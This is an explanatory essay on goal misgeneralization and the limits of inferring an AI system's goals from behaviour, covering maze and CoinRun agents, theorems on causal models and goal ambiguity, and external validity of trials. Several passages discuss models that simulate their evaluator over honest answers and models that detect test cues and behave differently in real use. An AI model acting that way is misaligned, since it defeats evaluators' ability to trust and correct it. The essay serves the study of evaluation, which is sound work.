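Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended one. In their two cheese games, all the training methods produced mice that scored well on non-distinguishing levels, including the mice that went to the wrong place when the cheese was moved.

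Bayes' rule shows how much each result is worth as evidence. Take two hypotheses, that the agent seeks the coin and that it runs right, and assume that it is equally skilled either way. After each result,

new odds = old odds × P(result | seeks the coin) / P(result | runs right).

On an original level, both hypotheses give the agent a 95% chance of getting the coin, so the ratio is 1 and getting the coin doesn't change the odds that the agent is a coin-seeker rather than a right-runner. With the coin in a random place, a coin-seeker might still get it 95% of the time, while a right-runner gets it 38% of the time. Each coin the agent collects there multiplies the odds by 2.5. If it collects ten in a row on independently generated levels, the odds that it seeks the coin go up by a factor of about 9,500.

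Steady performance is therefore evidence against a rival goal only on a distinguishing test, where ten levels may be enough. On other tests, no number of levels provides evidence about that rival, and a failure wouldn't have exposed the wrong goal either. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues give CoinRun with altered contrast as an example of lost skill. That failure shows that the agent can't see properly, but not which goal it is pursuing.

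Passing a distinguishing test counts only against goals that would have led to a lower score on it. An agent that picks up coins wherever they lie might still be after anything round and yellow. Position can also matter in ways that a few levels won't reveal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cheese in 122 different places in one maze and mapped where each mouse succeeded. Some mice that had mostly learned to find the cheese still did badly when it was in certain places.

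A team can also run a distinguishing test by accident. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection, in games of 25 steps. They then let it play for 200 steps, which looks like a routine endurance check. But by then the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were useless, and it kept collecting them when it could have been collecting apples. A team that tests many unusual conditions may run some distinguishing tests by chance, but it can't tell how many unless it knows which goals each test could have exposed.

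### Is this only shortcut learning?

A sceptic may say that machine learning already had terms for these failures and didn't need to talk about goals. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in more demanding conditions. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. A network could succeed by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The trained network used location, so varying the size of the objects would not have exposed its shortcut, though it would have exposed a network that counted pixels. The same reasoning applies to the coin example, but this network is an image classifier rather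 than an agent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a closely related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on new data from the training conditions. They found such models in medical imaging, language processing and other fields. The models had nearly equal scores on ordinary tests but behaved differently under stress tests, sometimes only because their random seeds differed. They argue that this often happens because the training data don't contain the cases that would separate one rule from another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same in their mazes. When they trained 512 agents to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, and testing any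 other agent would not have revealed this.

Geirhos and colleagues also give a reason to avoid talk of goals. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. They adapt his rule to machine learning, arguing that nobody should credit a model with a more advanced ability if a shortcut is enough to explain what it does.

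Much of this is right. The argument that a steady score can't distinguish two policies applies equally to two decision rules, so it can be made without the word "goal". In some cases the word adds very little. Shah and colleagues count a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but one could simply say that it uses snow as a cue. Gopher's needless question is a borderline case, since one could say that it copied the format of its ten examples, in which a question always came before the answer.

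The word "goal" becomes useful when a system takes many steps and adjusts them to its surroundings. "Run right" is a simple rule, but to follow it the agent has to time its jumps differently in every level. Someone who knows only where the agent is heading can predict where it will end up in levels nobody has seen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from shortcut *reward functions*. A system with a shortcut reward function has the wrong goal but can still find new ways to reach it.

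The best evidence that such descriptions are more than figurative comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach one object, or first one object and then another, and recorded which object each agent reached first when it faced two at once. There were 276 pairs of objects, and nothing in the training required an agent to choose consistently among them. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object using three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict its choices in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. An agent's choices therefore followed something close to a ranking, as one would expect if it had preferences, in the modest sense that attributing preferences to it helps to predict what it does.

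Brown and Young could also predict much of an agent's ranking from its training history. They fitted a simple model to the choices of agents with one round of training, and it predicted the choices of agents with two, though not perfectly. To fit the model, they needed to see how similar agents chose between objects, which can't be read from a steady score on the training task. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the gem. What an agent had learned to pursue in its first round of training still influenced its choices after a second round with a different target. The experiments used small mazes and a single type of network, so the particular preferences may not hold elsewhere.

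A wrong goal can also cause different harm from other failures. A system that has lost its skill mostly causes accidents, but a skilled system with the wrong goal can reach situations it would almost never reach by mistake. The agent with the anti-expert did this when it scored worse than chance. In such cases, a larger drop in score can mean that the system has kept more of its skill.

The right fix also depends on the type of failure. More practice on harder levels is a sensible remedy for an agent that keeps falling into pits, and its score will show whether the practice is working. But training on another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end won't help an agent that runs past coins. It may make things worse, because the agent will get better at reaching the wrong place while its score on the usual test rises.

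## What can be proved about a model's goals from its behaviour?

The game experiments show how particular agents responded to particular changes. A theorem can cover every agent of a given kind, and it can assume an observer with unlimited data, so that the result can't be due to too few tests. Several researchers have recently proved theorems of this kind about how much an observer could learn about an agent by watching it. The most encouraging result is about what the agent knows.

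### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that copes with a large enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure how well an agent copes by its regret. Utility is a number for how well things turn out by the standard of some goal, and regret is the utility an agent can expect to lose by not following the best policy:

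regret = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy.

The shifts are changes to the values of individual variables, such as fixing the temperature at 10°C or adding five degrees to it, and random mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened and can adapt its policy. If its regret is zero under all of these shifts, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct the causal diagram of everything that influences the utility, along with the probabilities. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate. The errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. (There are exceptions, but only in very finely tuned environments.)

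A small example shows how the proof works. An agent decides each morning, without looking outside, whether to take an umbrella. With the umbrella its utility is 0.7 whatever the weather. Without it, its utility is 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so it should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%. An observer wants to know what the agent has learned about the usual chance of rain, r. The observer looks at the agent's choices under a family of shifts in which someone makes it rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. The chance of rain is then

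p + (1 − p)r.

Suppose the agent starts taking the umbrella when p reaches 12.5%. At that point the chance of rain must be 30%, so 0.125 + 0.875r = 0.3, and r is 20%. The observer can calculate the agent's probability from the point where its decision switches, even though the agent never stated it.

The observer can find causes in the same way. If the observer forces a barometer's needle to "storm" and the agent still switches at 12.5%, the agent acts as if the needle has no effect on rain. If the observer lowers the air pressure and the switching point moves, the agent acts as if air pressure is a cause of rain. In their proof, Richens and Everitt do this systematically, looking for the mixtures at which the best decision changes and calculating the diagram and probabilities from them. They also tried the method on 1,000 small simulated environments.

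This means only that a neural network's policy carries the same information as a diagram, not that the network has a diagram stored inside it. Richens and Everitt illustrate the practical consequences with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment, and who can't run randomized experiments on them. A doctor who can make good decisions on any such ward must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another, and so must any medical AI with the same ability.

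The theorem doesn't establish what the agent is trying to do, because Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known. The umbrella calculation depended on that assumption. If the agent disliked carrying an umbrella enough to take one only when the chance of rain was above 50%, the same switching point of 12.5% would mean that r was 43%.

The theorem also assumes that the agent does well by this utility function under every shift, so nobody can use it to find out whether the agent does. The knowledge it guarantees is useful for any goal, because Richens and Everitt prove that someone with a correct causal model can work out the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. A doctor who understands how drugs work could use that knowledge to cure patients or to prescribe whichever drugs pay the largest commission.

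The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment it is deciding about, such as choosing whether to take an umbrella. It doesn't cover playing CoinRun, because each move changes what the agent faces next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like CoinRun, and Friedl and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have extended part of it.

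### When two goals fit the same training

Friedl and colleagues take up the question of the goal. Let U be the utility function that developers use in training, U′ a rival, and S the set of settings available for training. Their argument uses these definitions:

- *Goal-environment ambiguity.* In every setting in S, the policies that are best for U are exactly the policies that are best for U′.
- *Substantial divergence.* In at least one possible setting, every policy that is best for U′ does very badly by U.
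- *Goal misgeneralization.* The agent is optimal for U in every training setting, but in some new setting it is optimal for U′ and does very badly by U.

The flight-booking assistant fits these definitions if we ignore its random mistakes. U rewards buying the cheapest suitable flight, and U′ rewards buying the first suitable flight on the list. Training is ambiguous because the lists are sorted by price, so both goals favour the same flight. The goals diverge when sponsored flights appear out of price order.

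Friedl and colleagues then prove a lemma. Suppose that a training process might return any agent that is optimal for U throughout S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent U′, the process might return an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that follows a best policy for U′ in every possible setting, whether or not it is in S.
2. In each training setting, the agent's policy is best for U′. Because of the ambiguity, it is also best for U.
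3. The agent is therefore optimal for U throughout training, so the process might return it.
4. Because U′ diverges from U, there is a setting in which every best policy for U′ does very badly by U. That setting can't be in S, because in S the best policies for U′ are also best for U.
5. In that setting, the agent does as well as possible by U′ and very badly by U, so it misgeneralizes.

The argument does not depend on S being used for training, so S can also include every setting in which the developers test the agent. The agent then does as well in all of their tests as any agent could.

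Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to honesty. In one example, developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model might learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other setting, training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes during training, every optimal model simulates the evaluator. That case isn't goal misgeneralization, because the feedback was wrong.

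The lemma, which Friedl and colleagues call an impossibility result, rules out a guarantee of the intended goal by showing that training *may* produce the wrong one. It doesn't show how often this happens, and its assumption also allows training to produce an agent with the intended goal. Real training favours some policies over others, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found when only one of their 512 agents differed from the rest.

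The assumption that training might return any optimal agent partly reflects the developers' ignorance. Friedl and colleagues define a training process as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. The lemma would therefore not apply if developers understood what their training favours well enough to rule out the rival agent. They would need evidence about the training process to do this, because both agents do equally well in every setting in S.

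Including a training setting in which U and U′ call for different policies also avoids the lemma, because it removes the ambiguity. This works completely only if training reaches the best possible policy. Otherwise, a few such settings may not be enough, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem.

### What if an agent did well in every setting?

The lemma depends on S leaving some settings out. An agent that was optimal for U under every possible shift would have no setting left in which to misgeneralize. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, it would usually have learned the causal structure of its environment as well. Optimality under every shift would be enough for anyone who cares only about what a system does.

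No test set covers every shift. In an environment with only 20 yes-or-no variables, a tester can leave each variable alone, reverse it, fix it at yes or fix it at no. That makes 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and infinitely many random mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt also point out that some changes, such as the arrival of a new variable, aren't naturally described as interventions on the existing variables.

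A few well-chosen tests might be enough to recover an agent's causal model of the world, because a causal model of 20 variables can be far more compact than a list of a trillion shifts. But to calculate what the agent would do under all the other shifts, testers would also need its utility function, which is what they were trying to establish.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward, runs into the same problem. If an agent earned the same reward whatever it did, every policy would be optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour at all. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrasted an observer who sees one fixed environment, and can't identify the reward, with an observer who can choose the environments. They proved that the second observer can recover the reward as fully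 as is theoretically possible, and needs only a small number of experiments to do it. (Some uncertainty always remains, because doubling every reward changes no choices.)

The umbrella agent shows why choosing the environment helps. Suppose the observer replaces the weather with a lottery that makes it rain with probability p. The usual chance of rain no longer matters. The agent starts taking the umbrella at p = 30%, and from this the observer can work out how it weighs getting wet against carrying an umbrella.

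This helps testers only if the agent maximises one fixed reward in all the environments and the observer can create environments in which rival rewards lead to different choices. Amin and Singh's observer can make any action lead to any outcome within a fixed set of situations. A company testing an AI system usually has much less control, and may not know which situations belong in the set.

### The same goal and the same record, but different treatments

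Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) demonstrates this with an imaginary medical AI. The AI gives each patient one of two treatments, d = 0 or d = 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to be healthy afterwards. A variable Z is 1 if a patient's blood pressure is good and 0 if it isn't.

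Bellot and colleagues assume the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose whatever that model predicted would work best. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the observed results of each treatment in the training environment. Groundedness is a generous assumption, since it amounts to perfect knowledge of the training data.

Now the hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1 for everyone. The patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe. Two models of how they respond fit the training data perfectly:

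| Patient type | Usual Z | What works as usual | With Z fixed at 1, Model A | With Z fixed at 1, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| *Success rate of d = 0* | | *0.4* | *0.2* | *0.8* |
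| *Success rate of d = 1* | | *0.6* | *0.8* | *0.4* |

In the training environment, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a competent AI gives treatment 1 whichever model it has. Once everyone takes the second drug, an AI with Model A still gives treatment 1, while an AI with Model B switches to treatment 0. Watching the AI treat millions of ordinary patients would not show which model it had.

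The models differ only on patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is usually poor. They match on types 1 and 4, for whom the drug changes nothing. The training data include no patients of types 2, 3 or 5 with good blood pressure, so they contain no information about how such patients respond.

In Bellot and colleagues' example, Model A is the true one, so the AI with Model B would help 20% of patients when it could have helped 80%, even though its goal was exactly what the hospital wanted. The AI is wrong about how the patients respond, not about what to aim for, so this is not goal misgeneralization. An observer who saw only the switch to the worse treatment could easily conclude that the AI had the wrong goal.

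### How much the data can rule out

Bellot and colleagues also work out what an observer can conclude. They call an AI weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the data makes some alternative look better. The AI is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

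To find out whether the medical AI is weakly predictable, the observer looks at the gap between the success rates that the AI's model could predict for the two treatments. For the 40% of patients whose Z is already 1, the data settle the matter. Treatment 1 works for all of them, which is 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them, which is 20% of all patients. The other 60% might respond in any way. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for all of that 60% while treatment 0 works for all of them, so its lead over treatment 0 is

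0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

In the worst case for treatment 0, its lead over treatment 1 is

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

The observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B is the worst case for treatment 1 because its predicted success rates are 0.4 and 0.8.

The general theorem follows the same reasoning. Let Y = 1 mean that a patient is healthy afterwards, and write P_d for probabilities in the training environment under decision d. When an intervention fixes Z at z and the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

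P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z ≠ z).

The last term is the share of patients about whom the data don't help, so prediction gets easier when the new setting resembles what was already common in training. If the success rates among patients with good blood pressure stayed the same but more than two thirds of all patients had it, treatment 1 would do better in every model, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the AI in additional settings where researchers have fixed some of the relevant variables never loosens the bounds and can tighten them.

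The bounds become wider when the observer knows less:

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1's lead is at least | Treatment 0's lead is at least |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, and that the AI's model fits the data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The goal, and that the model fits approximately | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| That the AI has a proxy goal which agrees with 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how the proxy relates to the real goal | −1 | −1 |
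| That Z will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI has its own definition of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of the patients who are really healthy also meet that definition. Under treatment 1, at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of all patients would then meet it. Under treatment 0, every patient might meet it, including those who are really ill. Treatment 1's lead over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. By the same calculation, treatment 0's lead over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.18 − 1 = −0.82.

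As Bellot and colleagues infer from this, observers can still say something about an AI with a proxy goal. But the formula subtracts 1 from a product of two probabilities, so its result is never above zero. An observer who knows only how often the AI recognises real successes can't rule out any decision, even if the figure is 100%. The observer would also need to know how often the AI counts a failure as a success.

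Friedl and colleagues say this analysis applies only to proxies that remain correlated with the real goal after the shift. The calculation seems more general, because it requires the correlation to hold only in the training data and makes no assumption about how the AI's idea of health applies to the patients whose blood pressure changes.

The last row of the table comes from a theorem about unspecified shifts. Suppose the AI learns that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, but not what. Its model could then predict that each patient will have exactly the blood pressure at which treatment 1 fails and treatment 0 works, or the reverse. The data cover patients' responses only at their usual blood pressure, so they can't rule out either prediction. Bellot and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the data are. Developers who expect the world to change but can't say how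 are in much the same position.

Information about the new setting can narrow the range. If everyone knows that 90% of the new patients have good blood pressure, treatment 1's lead among those patients is at least −0.55, although the bound for treatment 0 stays at −1. Assumptions about the causal diagram can narrow the range further.

Bellot and colleagues also consider whether an observer could tell that an AI intends to be fair. They count an AI as intending to be fair if its model predicts that a decision would have turned out equally well for a person who had belonged to another group. If the average result for some group is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, any predicted difference from −0.7 to 0.3 is consistent with the data. The range always includes zero and is one unit wide, whatever the average. Behaviour alone can therefore never show that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it comes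 close to being fair.

All these bounds assume that the AI acts consistently on a single causal model without feedback loops, and that the observer has unlimited data. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may be less consistent.

### Models that can recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it can tell from a test cue, such as an unusually tidy prompt, that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what happens when models can respond to such cues, and introduces the term "normative indistinguishability". It applies when two hypotheses about a model's alignment predict the same observations in an evaluation but different behaviour elsewhere.

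Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a grid where an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in real use only half of the bridges have them. Three different agents can pass every test. One avoids lava everywhere. Another uses the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. The third has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, and it crosses safely when it sees guardrails but takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't.

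The paper's main theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the model in only a limited set of situations.
2. Some of the possible policies respond to test cues.
3. Two of the possible policies behave identically in the evaluated situations but differently in others.

Therefore, no test within the evaluation can distinguish those two policies. The proof multiplies the probabilities of each step in an interaction. These are the same for both policies, so everything the evaluator might see is equally likely under both.

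The theorem is correct, but the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and the proof never uses the second assumption. Two policies that ignored test cues would be just as hard to tell apart if they differed only in situations that nobody evaluated. The theorem therefore adds little to Cherep and colleagues' argument from pairs of policies or to Friedl and colleagues' lemma. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and says it doesn't make behavioural evaluation uninformative.

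A second result in the paper is more useful, because it limits how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test. This measures how much the observations reveal, and it is zero if they reveal nothing. Let V be the largest difference, for any set of actions, between the probability that the model chooses one of them in tests and in real use. If tests and real use are equally likely, and I is in units based on natural logarithms, then

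V ≤ √(2I).

A model can respond to being tested only through what it observes. If its only evidence is a yes-or-no cue that is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and V is at most 0.2. A model that refused every dangerous request in tests would then have to refuse at least 80% of them in real use, provided that the requests themselves did not reveal whether it was being tested. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the limit on V rises to 0.86, which allows almost any change in behaviour.

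This gives testers a reason to make tests look as much like real use as possible. But the quantity I must account for everything the model observes, including the situation itself. If a situation never occurs in tests, its appearance reveals that the model is not being tested, even if the testers have removed every deliberate cue. The limit also applies to behaviour averaged over all situations, so behaviour can change completely in rare ones, such as lists with sponsored flights, without exceeding the limit.

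## Why do results from well-run trials sometimes fail elsewhere?

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment, such as a drug or a new teaching method, and then compare how people do with and without it. A government that reads about a successful trial usually wants to know whether the treatment will work in its own schools or hospitals. Researchers in education, medicine and economics have argued for decades about when to expect trial results to hold elsewhere.

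### Internal and external validity

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) distinguishes internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the result generalises.

Campbell and Stanley gave the example of a researcher who wants to try out a teaching method. Nine school systems refuse to take part and a tenth agrees. The tenth probably has higher staff morale than the others and less fear of inspection. If high morale raises every pupil's score, it doesn't bias the trial, because pupils taught with and without the method benefit equally. But if the method works only when morale is high, the result will be correct for the tenth system but misleading for the other nine. Campbell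 and Stanley therefore described threats to external validity as interactions, in which the effect of the treatment depends on something else.

Even a questionnaire can interact with a treatment. Some people might watch a film against prejudice for its love story and never notice the message, but they could hardly miss it if they had just answered 100 questions about anti-Semitism. (This was a worry more than a finding. The few published studies showed either no such effect or a questionnaire that made the treatment work less well.)

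Campbell and Stanley accepted David Hume's point that logic never fully justifies a generalisation. Strictly speaking, a trial shows only what happened to people of a certain age and region, at one moment in history, at a particular barometric pressure and orientation in the earth's magnetic field. To generalise, researchers guess which of these conditions they can ignore. Researchers studying teaching can ignore the magnetic field, for example, though it matters in experiments on iron bars. They base these guesses on experience with their subject, not on the trial itself.

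Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, defined external validity as the validity of inferences about whether a cause-effect relationship holds across different people, settings, treatments and measurements. They give the example of a programme for drug abusers that worked in rural areas but not in cities, perhaps because drugs were easier to get in cities. They also describe an experiment in New Jersey that guaranteed families an income for three years. People might well behave differently if the guarantee were permanent. The result also depended on what the researchers measured. Wives worked fewer hours and teenagers were more likely to finish high school, but home ownership didn't change.

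Shadish and colleagues thought that few findings about society would count as generalising if the size of the effect had to stay constant. They preferred to ask whether the effect keeps the same direction, since a national policy can rarely suit every town and policymakers mainly fear doing harm somewhere. They made an exception for outcomes such as death, where a small difference in size can matter a lot. A government with a limited budget might want more exceptions, because a programme that helps slightly everywhere can still be a poor use of money.

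### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to smaller or ordinary classes, and those in the smaller classes did better on tests. In 1996, California began paying its schools to reduce class sizes, but evaluators found no clear improvement in achievement. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie made this one of the main cases in their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012).

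CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021) describes the reasoning behind such a policy as an argument from "it worked there" to "it'll work here", and compares it with dropping a hammer and a feather from a window. The hammer lands first almost anywhere on earth. On the moon they land together, because there is no air to slow the feather, and repeating the experiment in a thousand cities would not reveal this.

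California lacked some of what had made small classes work in Tennessee. It reduced class sizes statewide in a short time, so schools needed many more teachers and rooms quickly. They hired teachers with little experience, and some took over space used for other activities. Shadish and colleagues warn more generally that smaller classes may work well when there is money for classrooms and skilled teachers, but badly in temporary trailers with inexperienced teachers.

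Cartwright and Hardie call such conditions support factors, meaning things that a cause needs in order to produce its effect. Most causes need several. For example, a dropped match can start a forest fire, but only if it lands on something dry and it doesn't rain. Shadish and colleagues describe a cancer drug, Endostatin, that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory but not elsewhere, even when the Boston team sent other researchers its own supply. The Boston team had not known which details mattered, and the others succeeded only after visiting Boston to learn how to make, store and inject the drug.

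Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, uses a simple equation to show where support factors enter a trial. For each pupil,

Y = a + bX + W.

Here Y is the pupil's test score, and X is 1 in a small class and 0 in an ordinary one. The term a is a starting level, W covers the other causes of the score, and b is the effect of a small class on this pupil's score, in points. If randomisation makes X independent of the other terms, the difference in average score between the two groups is the average of b.

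Cartwright points out that the value of b depends on the support factors, so it is not a fixed property of small classes. Suppose a small class adds 8 points if the teacher is experienced and nothing otherwise. In a trial where 90% of pupils have experienced teachers, the average effect is 7.2 points. In a state where only 40% do, it is 3.2 points, although small classes work the same way in both places. The average is sure to carry over only if every combination of support factors is equally common in both places. Otherwise, Cartwright says, the averages match only by coincidence.

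A large programme can also use up the support factors it depends on. A trial in a few dozen schools barely affects the supply of teachers, but a statewide programme can exhaust it. California could have surveyed its teachers beforehand, found plenty of experienced ones, and still run short once every school started hiring.

Official advice often tells people to look for trials in places like their own. The US Department of Education, for example, recommended successful trials in at least two typical school settings, including some "similar to yours". Cartwright objects that this advice doesn't specify which similarities matter. She also discusses a housing experiment whose researchers said their results applied only to families like those in the study, who lived in high-rise public housing in the mid-1990s, had some interest in moving, and were organised enough to apply. She thought this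 looked like a list of everything the researchers could think of, and asked why it left out where the cities were.

Support factors depend on how the cause is supposed to work. Hardie (2012) gives the example of security cameras. If they reduce crime by leading to arrests, enough police must be nearby. If they work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. A city that knows only that cameras reduced crime somewhere else can't tell which support factors to check.

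### Feeding children in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project combined extra food and health care with lessons for pregnant women on feeding their children. It covered the Indian state's worst-nourished rural districts, where about 9 million people lived, and malnutrition there fell significantly. The World Bank's evaluators attributed between half and three quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programmes in the area. Cartwright describes the project's success as uncontroversial, although it was a large public programme rather than a randomised trial.

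The World Bank then funded a similar project in Bangladesh. According to a Save the Children UK assessment that Cartwright cites, malnutrition after six years was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it. The lessons had taught carers something, since those in the project areas generally knew more about looking after children.

Cartwright and Hardie argue that the mothers in Bangladesh often couldn't act on what they had learned, because in many households the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what. Teaching mothers had improved children's diets in Tamil Nadu because mothers there had more control over food. A principle that might hold in both places is that it helps to teach whoever chooses the food and shares it out, which in Bangladesh was often not the mother.

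The program in Bangladesh failed for a different reason than California's. Small classes could presumably have helped Californian pupils if the state had found the teachers. More or better lessons for Bangladeshi mothers would have changed little, because the mother's knowledge did not play the same part in deciding what a child ate. Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) therefore requires evidence of two facts before a result "there" can count as evidence about "here". The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and a complete set of its support factors must be present for at least some individuals here. Even then, one can conclude only that the policy will work for those individuals. Predicting the average effect would also require knowing how many of them there are.

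The World Bank's oversight is obvious in hindsight, but planners could have found out who buys the food in a village without running a trial. Cartwright thinks planners could often make better predictions if they thought to use knowledge they already have.

### What randomisation buys

Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, acknowledge that trials have the advantage of needing few assumptions and little prior knowledge, which helps to persuade people who distrust the researchers. A sceptic can believe that small classes raised scores in Tennessee without accepting any theory of how children learn.

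But Deaton and Cartwright think that people expect too much of randomisation, which doesn't make the two groups equal in everything except the treatment. Suppose a nutrition trial randomly assigns ten villages, two of which have a clinic, to two groups of five. There is a 44% chance that both clinics end up in the same group. Over many repetitions such imbalances would cancel out, but researchers usually run the trial once. A larger trial reduces the problem. Researchers can also put one clinic in each group, but only if they know that clinics matter, so even the internal question requires some thought about other causes.

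Deaton and Cartwright also stress that a trial's estimate applies to the people in the trial, who are often there because they were easy to recruit. A bigger sample of similar people would make the estimate more precise but would not make it apply to anyone else. They consider it unhelpful to demand external validity from a trial, because no trial can establish it alone. The result becomes useful elsewhere when researchers combine it with theory and other evidence to learn why a treatment works.

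### The first ten Opower sites

One response is to run more trials in more places. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) checks how well this works, using an unusually large set of trials. Opower, an American company, ran programmes for electricity suppliers to encourage households to save energy, typically by sending them reports comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. It tested these programmes in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households in total, or about 77,000 per trial.

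Allcott used detailed data from the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101. The predictions were substantially too high. The forecast could be wrong even if every early trial was sound, because the early sites were not typical. Allcott found that suppliers in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and that their customers responded to it more strongly. Suppliers also started with households that used a lot of electricity, so the average effect fell as they extended the programme to others.

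Forecasters can correct for a difference only if they have measured it. They may know how much electricity a household uses but have no record of how much a town's residents care about the environment. According to a World Bank blog post on site selection, it is notoriously hard to measure every characteristic that might matter. A forecaster would reasonably have felt more confident with ten good trials than with one, even though all ten could err in the same direction.

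The Opower trials are better evidence of this problem than the failures in California and Bangladesh, where many things changed at once and people had to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. But the trials cover one kind of programme in one country, and the error could go in the other direction elsewhere. For instance, if a charity begins where conditions are hardest, its early sites could do worse than later ones.

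Cartwright mentions a case with a similar risk. A study of 75 primary schools in Busia, Kenya, found that treating pupils for intestinal worms was a cheap way to improve attendance, and it helped to inspire programmes in 26 countries. But Busia had some of the highest infection rates in Kenya, and treating all children would probably have a smaller average benefit where fewer of them have worms.

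Choosing sites at random would remove the bias. Shadish and colleagues recommend this wherever it is feasible, but they found few examples, since it is expensive and the chosen sites have to agree to take part. As a more practical option, they advise deliberately picking sites that differ, such as public and private schools. If the effect appears in all of them, that is some reason to expect it in others, though researchers can only vary the features they think of.

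### The extrapolator's circle

All this suggests that anyone who wants to use a result in a new place has to study that place. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem with this, which he called the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a study's result to a new place, one has to know that the place is like the study's setting in the ways that matter. But someone who knew enough about the causes at work in the new place to establish this might already be able to work out the answer without the study.

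The circle is easiest to see in animal research meant to apply to humans. If scientists had to test a poison on people to find out whether rats were a good model of its effects, the rat studies would be useless. *Models and mechanisms*, an article on the subject, says that any solution must work with only limited information about humans and must justify extrapolation even when the animal and the human differ in causally relevant ways.

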